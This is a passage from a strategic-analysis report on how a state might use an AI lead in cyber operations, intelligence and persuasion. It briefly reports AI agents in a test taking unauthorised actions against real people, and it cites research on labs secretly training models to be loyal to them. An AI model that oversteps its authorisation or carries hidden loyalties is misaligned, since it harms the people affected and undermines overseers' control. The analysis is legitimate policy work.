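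Control of updates may give a company more bargaining power. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the classified version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company therefore cannot switch the model off, but it can stop supplying improvements. If A's government holds a frozen copy of a model that is six months ahead, it loses its advantage in six months. The company would lose a customer by withholding updates, and might provoke a seizure.

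Relocation is a weaker threat because the company would have to move its staff and find chips and data centres abroad. The June ban also suggests that Washington could quickly restrict what the company took with it.

The White House has also tried cooperation. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit covered in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No court can enforce it. Better controls might help a government trust a laboratory, but they do not give the government access to a model. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Such a body can coordinate agencies that disagree, as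 the NSA and the Pentagon's leaders did over Mythos. But the president cannot give it powers that Congress has not granted, so it could not, on its own authority, order a company to hand over a model.

### China's civil-military fusion

China addresses the same problem through civil-military fusion, a policy of opening civilian research, companies and talent to the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s. A Chinese laboratory that publicly refused the army would take a far greater risk than Anthropic did, and could hardly expect a court to protect it. If this saves State B three months of negotiation, it shortens State A's window on a software route by the same amount.

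The evidence on results is mixed. Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, wrote that the policy had achieved less than its reputation suggested, partly because bureaucratic barriers kept private firms out of defence work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined Chinese military contract notices for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes remained leading suppliers, but many newer firms without declared state ownership also won contracts.

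These awards show that private companies can sell to the Chinese army, but not how well the army uses what it buys. No Chinese official has complained to reporters about slow software as the American official did. Fusion probably helps most with getting access to a model and with the terms of that access. B would still have to connect the model to its own data, train its officers and decide when to trust the output.

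### A company with a lead of its own

If A's laboratory keeps its best model for itself, it can use the model to speed up its own research, design products or trade on financial markets. It can also sell access at home or abroad. The model also gives the laboratory bargaining power with governments. The NSA's use of Mythos during the ban suggests that even a hostile department may make an exception for a good enough product.

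But the laboratory has no army, territory or power to tax. It depends on a state for electricity, enforceable contracts and protection from foreign spies, and that state can arrest its managers or occupy its data centres. A laboratory that turned to illegal hacking would face opposition from its victims and its own government at the same time.

Companies have held the powers of a state before. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own troops and collected taxes in Bengal from 1765. But it operated under a British charter, and Parliament tightened its control in stages until the Crown took over in 1858. A modern laboratory would have to acquire soldiers and revenue without being stopped by a much stronger government.

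The laboratory might instead gain influence over forces the government already has. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the leaders of an AI project could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and that an army might then adopt those models. The Washington judges' concern about limits built into Claude is a far milder version of this fear. The plan would work only if the army relied on the models to use force and missed the hidden loyalty. Using several suppliers protects A against a refusal and would also make such a takeover harder, because no single laboratory's models would control all of A's forces.

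## What a lead gives in cyber operations

Once State A's government can run its best model, cyber operations are the fastest way to use it against State B. A cyber operation breaks into someone else's computers to copy information, change it or stop the machines from working. The tools are software, so A needs no factory or shipyard to make them, and copying a working tool costs almost nothing. Many of B's computers are already connected to networks that A can reach.

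A still needs people to choose targets, commanders to approve attacks and a version of the model without its commercial safeguards. When OpenAI tested ways of tricking GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, into forbidden cyber work, the model refused 91.5 per cent of the requests. The timing calculation's one-month conversion lag is therefore realistic only for a state that already has a trained cyber force and an agreement with its laboratory.

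### How well models attack simulated networks

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

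AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A newer version then finished 6 times out of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 times. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment.

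AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved it.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
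| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

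GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, money would hardly limit how many networks a state could attack at once.

AISI also measures progress with shorter, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each one, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The test can no longer measure the best models well, because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

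If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a six-month lead lets A's model handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as B's can. But progress is uneven, with large jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor solved it in every completed run. The advantage from a six-month lead could therefore vary greatly from one half-year to the next.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra is further evidence that the model was a large step. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Critical is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

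The label is a developer's judgement about its own product, and an outside test was less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

Differences between the tests may explain why Astra still beat Zero Energy. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models start with more access than AISI intended. The Last Ones is even easier, with no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

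Real networks also have weaknesses that a tidy simulation lacks, such as forgotten machines and careless users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own. He adds that the Zero Energy result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. B's armed forces presumably have such teams, so A should expect to do much better against B's ordinary companies than against its air defences.

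### How far behind the rival is

AISI has also compared closed American models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

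The size of the gap depends on the test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, finished that cyber range about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but in only one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also failed all 41 tasks in a test of the most serious kind of software attack, where the best models succeeded on about 20.

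A six-month lead is therefore a reasonable assumption for the running case, although B's government might have a better unreleased model, or a stolen one. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, and B could use those without its own research programme.

### From access to power

Access to a computer gives A power only if A can use it to learn, damage or prevent something that matters to B. Espionage is the easiest use, because the attacker can succeed without the victim noticing. In 2020 Russian intelligence spent months inside the networks of at least nine American federal agencies. With such access, A might learn B's war plans, the state of its coastal defences or how much B would really sacrifice for the island, but knowing this would not change how much B is willing to sacrifice.

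Disruption puts more pressure on a rival but also alerts it. In the autumn of 2026, attackers using AI tools hit several Western governments. Canada found a breach in its export-permit system on 25 November and had restored the service by 28 November. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and had most of the affected applications working again by 19 November (WXXI News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack*, 2026). Britain's welfare department took its online services down but kept paying pensions and benefits (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026).

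These attacks are a poor test of coercion because nobody has publicly identified the attackers, who may have wanted data rather than concessions. Britain has also not published evidence of exactly how they used AI. But the incidents suggest that a functioning state can lose some services for days or weeks and still govern.

Some of AI's benefit to attackers also seems to be available to everybody. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the NCSC found recent AI-assisted attacks exploited known weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China and North Korea have used the same open-source attack software that investigators reportedly found in the Commission case. A's lead therefore helps it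 only where its model can do more than these tools.

A could threaten something worse, such as long power cuts, unless B gave up the island. The threat would work only if B believed it, but any detail that made it believable might also help B find and fix the weakness. Damage to industrial equipment, as in the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, can delay a programme without persuading its owner to abandon it.

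Cyber operations are most valuable to A when they support a military attack, because a few hours of confusion can matter if troops are ready to exploit it. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's armed forces also used. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. A similar operation could blind B's coastal radars or delay its reinforcements while A's ships approached. If it also affected B's nuclear command systems, even by accident, A would be in far greater danger.

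### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers an explanation for why cyber operations so often achieve less than governments expect. It treats them as a form of subversion, in which an attacker secretly exploits a system and turns it against its owner. It argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two.

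Speed here is how soon an operation produces its effect, and intensity is how large that effect is. Control is the attacker's hold on the target system and its ability to keep the effects where it wants them. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works, so is more likely to make mistakes. A larger effect usually requires exploiting more systems, which gives the victim more chances to notice and the attacker more ways to lose control.

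Maschmeyer's evidence is a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Russian hackers spent at least six months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies before cutting off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. They kept the effect within a few regions, and engineers restored power within about six hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread much faster and did around $10 billion of damage, but it escaped from Ukraine and hit companies around the world, including some in Russia.

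Better AI relaxes the limit on speed more than the other limits. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that states may now make enormous numbers of attempts at any problem where answers are easy to check. Finding software flaws is often such a problem. A can run a copy of the software on its own computers and let the model try thousands of ideas, losing only computing time when they fail. Trial and error is much riskier inside B's live network, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

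A lead's effect on the intensity of attacks is less certain. A can attack more targets at once because it no longer needs a team of experts for each. Causing serious physical damage is harder because the attacker must understand the particular machines, their safety systems and how operators will respond when something goes wrong. AI solved the Cooling Tower range in three of ten attempts, which suggests that models are making progress towards this, but the range had no operators trying to stop the attack.

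Judging by the public evidence, control has improved least. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, even though Astra was much better at finding flaws. AI agents can also go beyond their instructions. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test, and found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, but a state that used a model for attacks would probably do the same. An agent that acts without authorisation could expose A's operation or damage a neutral country.

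AI might eventually improve control too. It could build a replica of B's network from stolen documents and rehearse an attack on it many times. A would then be faster without being more careless, but would still have to choose between acting now and preparing for longer.

Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-off applies in every strategic context because all these operations depend on secret exploitation. They therefore tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. His evidence predates today's models, so AI may have weakened the pattern. But forcing B to give up territory within six months is about as important and urgent as a goal can be, so A should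 not count on cyber operations to achieve it.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

A can use the same model to protect itself. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for problems in their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. If A does this across its government, power companies and banks, B will find fewer weaknesses when it gets an equally good model.

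Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it. A model may find one overnight, but somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and some old equipment can't be patched at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to close flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. If B's ministries take months to fix their flaws, A's advantage lasts longer.

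But where both countries use the same software, A cannot easily repair its own systems without helping B. If A tells the manufacturer about a flaw, the manufacturer publishes a fix that B can install too. If A keeps quiet in order to attack B, its own hospitals and companies stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The United States has a formal process in which agencies argue over which flaws to disclose. A can avoid the choice only for software that B alone uses, or for military systems that A can repair in secret.

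A's government does not fully control this choice either. OpenAI wants its most capable models to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Once a company fixes a flaw with such a model, A's cyber force can no longer use that flaw against users who install the fix. The companies that give A its lead therefore also shorten the time A has to exploit that lead.

### A's window against B

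Defence can lengthen or shorten the six-month window in the first section's software case. If A has repaired its own systems by month 7, B will not be able to match A's effect with its new model, and A's window stays open until B has repaired its systems too. If B repairs or disconnects its systems early, the window closes before B has a comparable model.

The table assumes that B gets an equal model in month 6 and then needs four months to repair its systems. Either side needs one month to attack ordinary networks and six to attack well-guarded military networks. Where software makers publish fixes, they do so in month 2 and B installs them by month 3. These figures are all illustrative.

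| Case | A can act from | Window closes | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, no early repairs | Month 1 | Month 7, B can do the same to A | 6 |
| Ordinary networks, A has repaired its own | Month 1 | Month 10, B finishes repairs | 9 |
| Ordinary networks, makers publish fixes | Month 1 | Month 3, B installs them | 2 |
| Ordinary networks, B disconnects them | Month 1 | Month 2 | 1 |
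| Guarded military networks | Month 6 | Month 10, B finishes repairs | 4 |
| Guarded military networks, makers publish fixes | Month 6 | Month 3, B installs them | None |

A window of two to six months against ordinary networks seems most plausible. A nine-month window would require A to repair nearly everything it depends on, including thousands of private networks that its government does not run. B could shorten the window by disconnecting its networks, but disconnecting its banks and ports for long would cause some of the same harm as an attack by A. Disconnection makes more sense for a few military systems, which are also the ones A most needs to reach.

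The window would close at different times for different systems. B would repair some in a week and overlook others for years, and A might keep access it gained before a repair. A flaw in widely used software would probably be fixed sooner than one in a program that only B's army uses, because many more people would be looking for it.

If A wants to combine a cyber operation with a landing on the island, its existing ships and aircraft must be ready within those few months. The new drones would not arrive until month 36 in the hardware case. By then B would have repaired the flaws that A found at the start. A could repeat the operation only if it were still ahead in AI and its newer model could find new flaws.

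## Intelligence on rivals

State A also needs to know where State B has placed its coastal defences, how many missiles it holds in reserve and how hard it would fight for the island. *Strategic transparency* means seeing a rival's forces, resources and plans well enough to base decisions on them. AI could increase this transparency quickly, because intelligence agencies already hold far more recordings, pictures and documents than their staff can examine.

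### From raw data to a forecast

Agencies collect raw data from satellites, intercepted signals, human sources, public records and cyber espionage. AI can suggest where to point a satellite next, but it cannot produce images of places that no satellite passes over. Except in cyber espionage, A's lead therefore helps more with interpreting data than with collecting it.

The most obvious gain is in translating and sorting intercepted material. Suppose A intercepts a million hours of B's phone calls a month and a linguist can listen to 100 hours a month. A would need 10,000 linguists to hear everything. A model could transcribe and translate all the calls, then pick out the 1,000 hours most likely to matter, which ten linguists could check. Well before the current boom in generative AI, a Silicon Valley firm used AI to collect and analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking for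 American agencies. Fortune (2024) reports that the results far exceeded those of human-only analysis. But a model six months behind the best could probably do most of this sorting too, so B would get much the same benefit.

The next step is to combine many weak signals into one picture. A fuel delivery to a base means little by itself, but if the base also cancels leave and stocks up on blood for transfusions, it may be preparing for an operation. The Pentagon's Maven system developed in this direction. It began by classifying objects in drone footage. The journalist Katrina Manson explained in a Carnegie Endowment interview that a colonel on the project then pushed for a single digital map of the battlefield that included AI, a controversial decision within the team. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. Anne Neuberger,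 a former White House official they interviewed, sees a danger to American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

Finally, A would try to predict B's decisions. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had become about as accurate as experts at forecasting world events. But average accuracy over many questions is weak evidence of accuracy on one rare decision. B's leaders may have faced a choice like the one over the island only once or twice before, so a model would have few examples to learn from and A would have almost no way to check its forecast.

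### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the early 1990s, distinguished secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows, such as the number of missiles in B's coastal bunkers. A mystery is a question that nobody can yet answer for certain, such as whether B's leaders will fight if A lands troops. If they haven't decided, A could steal every file in B's capital and not find the answer.

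Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, satellite pictures showed its troops massing near the border. American and British intelligence concluded that Vladimir Putin would attack. French intelligence doubted it, partly because it correctly judged that Russia would lose a great deal by invading. American officials, though right about the invasion, expected Kyiv to fall within days because they underestimated how well the Ukrainians would fight.

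AI helps more with secrets, though some are easier to uncover than others. Pruet and colleagues call facts about the physical world technological secrets. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers later discovered it independently. A's model might likewise rediscover a trick used in one of B's weapon designs, without any spying. A's lead should help a lot here, since the side with the better AI scientist is likely to discover such facts first, but A would still not know whether B had built the weapon.

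The same paper calls facts about the human world, such as what ministers said about a war plan, social secrets. It suggests that, at the extreme, AI might closely approximate what ministers said behind closed doors without any spying or leaks. A simulation that good would also reduce some mysteries. But B's ministers would react to A's moves, and if they suspected that A could predict them, they might deliberately do something else.

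AI could also make some secrets harder to find. A conventional weapons programme needs test sites and thousands of staff, but a country that makes its discoveries inside a small data centre gives a rival little to observe.

### The contest between finding and hiding

RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published by War on the Rocks, recalls that around 2000 Admiral Bill Owens predicted American commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. Two decades of progress in information technology did not give them that ability. The commentary concludes that technologies of misdirection seem to be winning and that deception could be AI's most important military use.

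RAND's study *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?* gives an economic reason to expect this: deceiving a rival may be cheaper than seeing through the deception. B knows which of its launchers are real, while A has to investigate every possible launcher. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. With AI, B could also fill a network that it expects A to penetrate with thousands of forged war plans at almost no cost, and A would have to work out which one was genuine. Another RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI that exploit deception.

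The side searching for weapons may have the advantage over the side hiding them, because sensors are getting cheaper and more numerous. Commercial satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, and radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness. A wooden launcher may fool a camera, but it gives off no engine heat and sends no radio messages. B must also keep up the deception week after week, and a real launcher has a crew who drive, eat and need fuel. The more kinds of sensor A has, the more of this activity B must fake. Forging plans is also risky for B, because its own officers may believe them.

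Which side wins probably depends on what B is trying to hide. B can hardly conceal a shipyard or the loading of an invasion fleet. It has a much better chance of hiding a small mobile unit or the purpose of a visible exercise. B's manufacturing capacity also gives it an advantage in making physical decoys. A's best protection may be to keep its detection model secret, because B can test its decoys only against the models it has.

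A's lead could also help it deceive B. Some moves look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. Pruet and colleagues use "trap depth" to mean the number of steps a player must look ahead to notice this. If A's model can plan 12 steps ahead and B's only 8, A could set a 10-step trap that B would not see. For example, B might move its reserves to meet an apparent landing and later find that it could no longer supply them. This advantage could disappear abruptly, because B would see the trap once its model could plan 10 steps ahead.

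### Why cheap prediction makes judgement more valuable

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI makes prediction cheaper. Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information, so it includes identifying a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting an attack. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, just as cheaper coffee raises demand for milk. Prediction needs data, and people have to judge what to predict and how to act on the result. The article therefore concludes that AI is likely to make people more important in war.

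Its framework yields four situations:

| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automation works well | People and machines should work together |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | People should decide |

When A sorts intercepted calls by language, it has plenty of examples to learn from, and everyone agrees on the right answer. It has few good examples for deciding whether B is bluffing, and analysts may disagree about the answer. A better model may not fix the lack of good data or settle the disagreement, and B has every reason to corrupt the data A relies on.

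The main objection is that AI has changed since 2022. Today's models can compare options and give reasons for choosing one, which looks more like judgement than prediction. A could ask its model whether the island is worth the risk of war and might get a sensible answer. But the answer would depend on how much A's leaders value the island, and they would have to tell the model that or rely on its estimate.

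### Whether to believe the result

A leader has to believe an inference before acting on it, and believing too readily can be dangerous. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported one such case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it.

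The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst from Special Operations Command gave a chatbot both classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a report, which went out across the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

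CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. The story is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. One source told CNN of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but CNN's story doesn't establish how often they happen.

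If the account is right, the second use of AI was particularly dangerous because it made the claim look like a finished intelligence report without adding any evidence about the cargo. Some officials also told CNN that rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce more work faster, which leaves less time for checking.

Checking intelligence takes trained people as well as time. The Decoder reports that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note identifying one as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

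### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate detection system can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose A is looking for 100 missile launchers among 100,000 vehicles. Its system detects 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It flags 99 launchers and 999 of the other 99,900 vehicles, so only about 9 per cent of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

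The odds give the same result. Before the search, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 999. The system is 99 times as likely to flag a launcher as any other vehicle, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 10. If a second system is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, a flag from it multiplies the odds by 99 again, to nearly 10 to 1.

| Search | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share that are launchers |
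|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| One system with a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent systems must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Three independent systems must agree | 97 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Two systems that make identical mistakes | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent systems, B adds 1,000 perfect decoys | 98 | 990 | 9% |

In this example, a second independent source helps A more than a model with a tenth of the false alarms. A six-month lead might give A the better model, but a new kind of sensor could take years to build. Two models that examine the same photograph are not independent, because a misleading shadow could fool both, but a photograph and an intercepted radio message are much closer to independent. A thousand decoys that pass both tests as often as real launchers do would leave A no better off than it was with one source.

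How certain A needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A 9 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher is a good enough reason to point another satellite at it, but a very poor reason to fire a missile at it. Requiring more tests to agree also means missing more launchers, about one for each extra test. Missing one hardly matters if A wants to weaken B's coastal defences, but it could be disastrous if that launcher carries a nuclear missile.

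### What better knowledge is worth

Knowing how much a rival will concede can help a state get a better deal. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan asked for seven tons of major warships for every ten the United States had. American codebreakers read a cable telling Japan's negotiators to accept six if they had to, and the Americans held out until Japan did. But Japan also knew that the United States could outbuild it if the talks failed, and in return for accepting six it won limits on new American bases in the western Pacific. If A learned that B would give up the island to avoid a long blockade, A would still need the ships to mount one.

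More knowledge could also prevent a war that neither side wants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and reduce conflict from misperception. It also warns that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win. A clearer view of B's defences could make victory look more certain than it is and tempt A to attack.

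Earlier warning gives a government time to prepare. The warnings of early 2022 did not stop Russia's invasion, but Ukraine moved some aircraft and air-defence units before the first missiles arrived, because it had those forces and somewhere to put them. Three weeks' warning that B was about to reinforce the island would be useful to A only if A had troops within reach.

Better targeting depends even more directly on other equipment. CSET explains that Soviet theorists in the 1980s worried about the United States combining surveillance with precision weapons, because the combination threatened the Soviet advantage in troop numbers. A's new drones will not be ready until month 36, so until then A could strike the targets it finds only with its existing missiles and aircraft.

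Acting on intelligence can also reveal its source. During the Second World War, British codebreakers learned the routes of Axis supply convoys in the Mediterranean. Before an attack, the RAF often sent a reconnaissance plane to be seen overhead, so that the enemy would blame the plane. Suppose A's agencies have already connected the model to their data and can use it from month 1, as in the software case. If A visibly acts on what it has learned in month 3, and B changes its codes and routines by month 4, A's window is three months instead of six. A could keep the full six months by doing nothing that revealed the source, but it would have to leave some of its best intelligence unused.

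## Persuasion and negotiation

State A could also try to win the island through persuasion or negotiation. It might sway voters in other countries, persuade State B's officials, or use its model to bargain better. Persuasion needs no factories, and State A could deploy a chatbot as soon as someone had written its instructions. If persuasion worked on enough people, it would be one of the fastest ways to turn an AI lead into political power.

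### Chatbots against expert persuaders

AI models are already more persuasive than very good human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

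| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

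AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

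When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Getting people to act is different from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested chatbots on 14,779 British adults. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

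Voters' views of famous candidates move less than their views on policy. Before the 2024 American election, a six-minute chat with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

### How much a lead adds

A's six-month lead matters here only if a better model is also much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured what makes a model persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, by testing 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

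| Change to the model | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

To build the reply-picker, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. B could do the same with a model that anyone can download, so it would not need to match A's best system. A's laboratory might keep an advantage if it has far more conversations to train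 on.

Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to argue with facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims, against 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the debater experiments, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

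Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself aids persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found it 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations with chatbots did no better than a single basic argument. If that result holds more widely, A's advantage in persuasion is smaller still.

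### From one conversation to an election

American campaigns began texting voters with AI on a large scale in 2026. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Just over 10,000 of them, about 1 per cent, replied, according to the group's figures in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but her victory doesn't show whether the chatbot changed any votes.

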